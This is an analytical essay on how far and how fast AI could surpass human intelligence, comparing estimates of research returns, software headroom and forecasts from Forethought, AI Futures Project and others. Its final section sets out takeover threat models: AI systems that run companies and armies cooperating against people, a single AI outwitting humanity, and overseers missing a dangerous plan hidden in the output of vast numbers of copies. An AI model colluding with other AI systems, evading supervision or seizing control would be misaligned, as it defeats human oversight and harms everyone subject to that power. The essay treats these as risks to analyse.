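A forecast of superintelligence depends on how far above human ability AI can get, how fast it gets there, and how much difference a given lead in ability makes in the world. AI could improve very quickly and then level off just above the best people, or it could take a century to get far beyond them. Even a big lead in ability might bring little power. People often treat these three questions as one when they predict that AI will far surpass us soon after it matches the best researchers.

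### Good's intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in a 1965 paper. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that it would leave human intelligence far behind.

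Good's definition assumes headroom because it puts the machine far above people. He also assumed that each machine could improve on the last by an amount that matters. But the gains could shrink. The first machine might score 100 on some scale of ability and its successor 110, with every later gain half the one before. Each machine would then design a better one forever, but none would reach 120.

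*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, notes that Good's idea had more to do with how the explosion begins. His argument is little help in predicting how long it would last or where it would stop.

### Doublings of software per doubling of research

Researchers at Forethought replaced Good's "unquestionably" with a number that people can try to estimate. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. The returns parameter, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But the next doubling also takes more research than the last. Together these give

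time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research, but the researchers work twice as fast, so every doubling takes the same time. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 29 per cent less time than the one before, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so progress slows.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from past software research that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Forethought estimates a chance of about 50 per cent that software feedback alone would sustain acceleration. It estimates about 65 per cent for AI that designs better chips and about 80 per cent for AI and robots that build more of them, though designing chips and building factories take longer than rewriting software.

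The value of r is very uncertain. In a later model, Davidson and Thomas Houlden let it range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and at the top it takes about 40 per cent less time. They estimated a 60 per cent chance that AI able to do all AI research would make more than three years of normal progress in one year, and a 20 per cent chance that it would make more than ten. One reader complained that half the inputs to an important estimate were based on guesses by five employees of AI companies.

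Better surveys would help only a little, because the historical record mixes two causes of progress. AI companies hired more researchers every year, but they also gave them far more computing power for experiments. If most of the progress came from the experiments, a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would achieve much less than we would expect from the record.

The value of r also can't stay above 1 forever. Eth and Davidson accept that a fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so r must fall as software approaches the best of them. They expect this limit to be far above the first AI that can do all AI research, partly because humanity still benefits from adding researchers and letting them specialise. This suggests that research as a whole has room to improve, but it's weaker evidence about how clever a single researcher could be.

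### Forty doublings or ten

Forethought estimates that software has 12 orders of magnitude of headroom, or about 40 doublings. As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose the first doubling takes three months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, which corresponds to an r of about 1.18. All 40 doublings then take about 30 months. If the ceiling is only three orders of magnitude up, there are about ten doublings, and they take about 20 months. Software at the higher ceiling is a billion times more efficient than at the lower one, but AI reaches it only about ten months later.

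| Each doubling takes | r | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent less time than the last | 1.18 | 20 months | 30 months |
| the same time | 1 | 30 months | 10 years |
| 10 per cent more time than the last | 0.88 | 4 years | 111 years |

So a small change in r can affect the timing far more than a huge change in the ceiling. All three rows are well within Davidson and Houlden's range.

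In this arithmetic the ceiling does not affect when AI reaches any level below it, so believing the ceiling is low is not in itself a reason to expect AI to take longer to match the best researchers. In practice r would probably fall gradually, so a low ceiling would start to slow progress while AI was still some way below it. Forethought also warns that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before AI reaches any physical limit.

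The later doublings in the top row are hard to believe, because the last of the 40 takes a day and a half, while training a large model takes months. If no doubling could take less than a month, all 40 would take just over four years, and the first ten would still take 20 months.

Even the lower ceiling would allow a large change. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse put the gap between GPT-2, which wrote grammatical nonsense, and GPT-4 at five to six orders of magnitude of effective compute. Three orders of magnitude is about half that gap, and twelve is a little more than twice it. But nobody knows whether another gain of that size would add as much ability.

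### Harder ideas and scattered insights

The philosopher David Thorstad, in a 2024 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, doubts that self-improving AI would get far beyond people. He argues that good ideas get harder to find. From the early 1970s, chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by the 2010s keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. He also argues that one slow step can delay a whole process, and that exponential growth in computing power has usually brought only steady gains in performance, including in chess.

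The chip figures support Thorstad's argument less than they seem to. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled more than twenty times over the same four decades. That gives an r of about five. Ideas did get harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to stop an explosion if better chips could have done the research themselves. But a chip with twice as many transistors isn't twice as good at designing chips.

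Thorstad's point about steady gains is stronger, but it applies mainly to how capable each AI is. Software that becomes a thousand times more efficient can run a thousand times as many AI researchers, which is enough to keep the feedback going in Forethought's model, but each researcher might be only slightly cleverer. Thorstad also thinks that people who expect an intelligence explosion need to provide strong evidence, whereas Yudkowsky puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks progress would stop near the human level. Assigning the burden of proof doesn't settle this disagreement, and the estimates of r are too uncertain to settle it either.

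In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) use an economic model to answer the worry about slow steps. In their model, progress in one field of research helps others, and higher output pays for more research. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. That condition is important because a bottleneck is usually a task that nobody has managed to automate.

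The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on this subject in 2008, has a different objection. He thinks machines could speed up growth enormously, and suggested that year that the world economy might one day double in a month or less instead of about every 15 years. But he doubts that a single AI project could leave everyone else behind. In his view, most innovation comes from many small insights that people across the economy pick up as they use a technology, so one team could not easily find them all, however good its machine.

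General-purpose models weaken this objection, because a company can train one system on what people have written about every field and then learn from millions of users. But several companies have been doing this at about the same time, which fits Hanson's picture. Scattered innovation also needn't be slow. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating other sectors by only 5 per cent sends growth towards infinity within six years, though real growth would hit a limit first. Hanson's argument is therefore mostly about who would be ahead, and doesn't settle how far AI could surpass human intelligence.

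### Whether the feedback already sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reject Good's "unquestionably" for the same reason as Thorstad, since automated researchers could still face diminishing returns. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it requires

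return to research × extra research effort per gain in capability × gain in capability per gain in efficiency > 1

The return to research has the same role as r. They set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their figures, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the next doubling to come as quickly as the last, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15 per cent.

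Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at 9 per cent per point or less. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was still in doubt. By 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, whereas 15 per cent per point would have made them roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude the feedback isn't yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

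This conclusion could easily change with better data. By one estimate they cite, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research inputs still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, which is below their estimate of the actual gain. But they also cite a survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Over the same 16 points, that is 2 to 4 per cent per point. In a July note for METR (2026), a research group that measures AI's abilities, two of the authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

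*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares today's agents to a robot that helps pick apples, because so far they have mostly found the low-hanging fruit. In the paper's model, each component has its own ceiling. Code that already uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency, for example, can improve only twofold. If training an AI system involves two steps of equal cost and AI makes one of them almost free, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient. Progress would then come in a spurt and stall until AI could improve the other step.

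The number of chips may also limit how far software can improve. Hans Gundlach and others estimated that new training algorithms improve efficiency by about 2.5 times a year in the largest models but only 1.5 times in small ones. In the most extreme version of this pattern that Cunningham and colleagues consider, better algorithms stop helping beyond a level set by the available computing power. A company with a fixed stock of chips would then stop making progress, possibly long before it had gained 12 orders of magnitude. They point out that the pattern could instead arise because companies have been building ever larger models, which has given researchers little reason to look for algorithms that work well in small ones.

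Finally, AI could get much better at AI research without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to work that computers can easily check is more likely in the near term than a general one. If so, we could learn little from measurements of AI research about the headroom in other fields.

### From automated coder to superintelligence

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers AI progress all the way to superintelligence. It starts from the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI then gets better at choosing which experiments to run, a skill the group calls research taste. Progress accelerates if research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find, so the model depends on an assumption much like Forethought's r.

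The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligent by that December. The group estimated that human researchers alone would need about 95 years for the last step, from an AI vastly better than the best AI researchers to one vastly better at everything. It cut this to a month or two by assuming AI would make research 250 to 2,000 times faster. If AI made research only 20 times faster, the same step would take nearly five years.

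The group's later revisions are mostly about when this stretch begins, and an earlier start isn't evidence of a higher ceiling. The 2025 model forecast the Automated Coder three to five years later than the previous model had. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 the group reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again, and that it was somewhat more confident in them because its model and evidence had improved.

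The group's definition of superintelligence does require a high ceiling. It resembles Bostrom's, except that AI's lead over the best people must be twice as large as their lead over a typical professional. This is possible in chess, where a typical grandmaster is rated about 2,500 and Carlsen's peak was 2,882. AI would need a rating of about 3,650, which is roughly Stockfish's.

An AI may be unable to meet this definition of superintelligence in forecasting. The Good Judgment Project's superforecasters had an average error score of 0.25, and its other forecasters averaged 0.37. Under the definition, a superintelligence would have to average about 0.01, which would mean knowing almost every outcome in advance. The other forecasters were volunteers, so a comparison with professionals would probably be less demanding. But if many important tasks have as much irreducible error as forecasting,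 no AI could meet the definition, however quickly it improved.

Surveys of experts also combine how fast machines will improve with how far they can. In 2022 AI Impacts asked 738 machine-learning researchers what would happen once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was a 10 per cent chance of machines vastly better than people at all professions within two years of that point, and 60 per cent within thirty. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom got 10 and 75 per cent. A researcher who answers 60 per cent might doubt that machines can ever get so far ahead, or might expect it to take longer than thirty years.

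Questions about speed alone are easier to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite forecasts from August 2025 of whether effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. These forecasts are about how quickly AI's resources grow, and are compatible with almost any ceiling on intelligence.

### Which dangers need a high ceiling

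The ceiling matters most for how far one AI project could get ahead of the others. Suppose two companies follow the accelerating path in the illustration, one six months behind the other. With a ceiling at ten doublings, the leader's software is never more than about 20 times as efficient as its rival's, and the rival catches up six months after the leader levels off. With a ceiling at 40 doublings, the leader's software is about 100 times as efficient as its rival's after two years and more than 300,000 times as efficient five months later.

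Software that is 100 times as efficient would let the leading company run 100 times as many AI workers on the same chips. Those extra workers could be decisive in writing software or breaking into computers. But the company might need months to turn its advantage into factories or weapons, and if the ceiling were low, its rivals would have caught up by then.

Many of the dangers associated with superintelligence could arise without AI being far more intelligent than people. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if total research effort grew about 600-fold over ten years, the world would see a century's worth of technological progress in that decade. They raise the required growth to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and limited equipment. In their conservative scenario, companies can't train larger models and AI's work on its own software doesn't cause runaway progress, but AI research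 effort still grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches the effort of all human researchers.

The conservative scenario does need headroom in algorithmic efficiency, which it assumes will improve 10,000-fold. That gain could all go into running more copies, so the best AI need not think any better. If algorithms did not improve at all, the scenario's extra chips would still provide a thousandfold increase, which is more than the original 600 but well short of 10,000.

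MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people and governments could not keep up with changes this fast. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. The dangers they list include new weapons, a seizure of power by whoever controls the AI, and the better-known danger of AI itself taking over.

| Outcome | What it would take |
|---|---|
| AI replaces most office workers | Cheap copies as good as ordinary professionals |
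| A century of technological change in a decade | Very many expert-level copies, with enough laboratories and equipment |
| A small group seizes power with an obedient AI workforce | Many expert-level copies under its control |
| AI systems that run companies and armies take over together | Many expert-level copies that cooperate against people |
| One project overtakes the rest of the world within months | Rapid progress and a high ceiling on software |
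| One AI with few resources defeats an alert humanity | A great deal of headroom in strategy, persuasion or weapons design |

People supervising AI could miss a dangerous plan because a million fast copies produce far more work than anyone can read. This could happen even if no copy were smarter than a person. Deutsch thinks that no mind could produce a plan people would be unable to understand even with unlimited time and help.

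A low ceiling on intelligence would be most reassuring about the scenario in which a single AI starts with almost nothing and outwits everyone, and much less reassuring about AI that people have already put to work everywhere. If every developer ended up with equally capable AI, the number of copies each could run would matter more, and the developer with the most chips and electricity would have the advantage.
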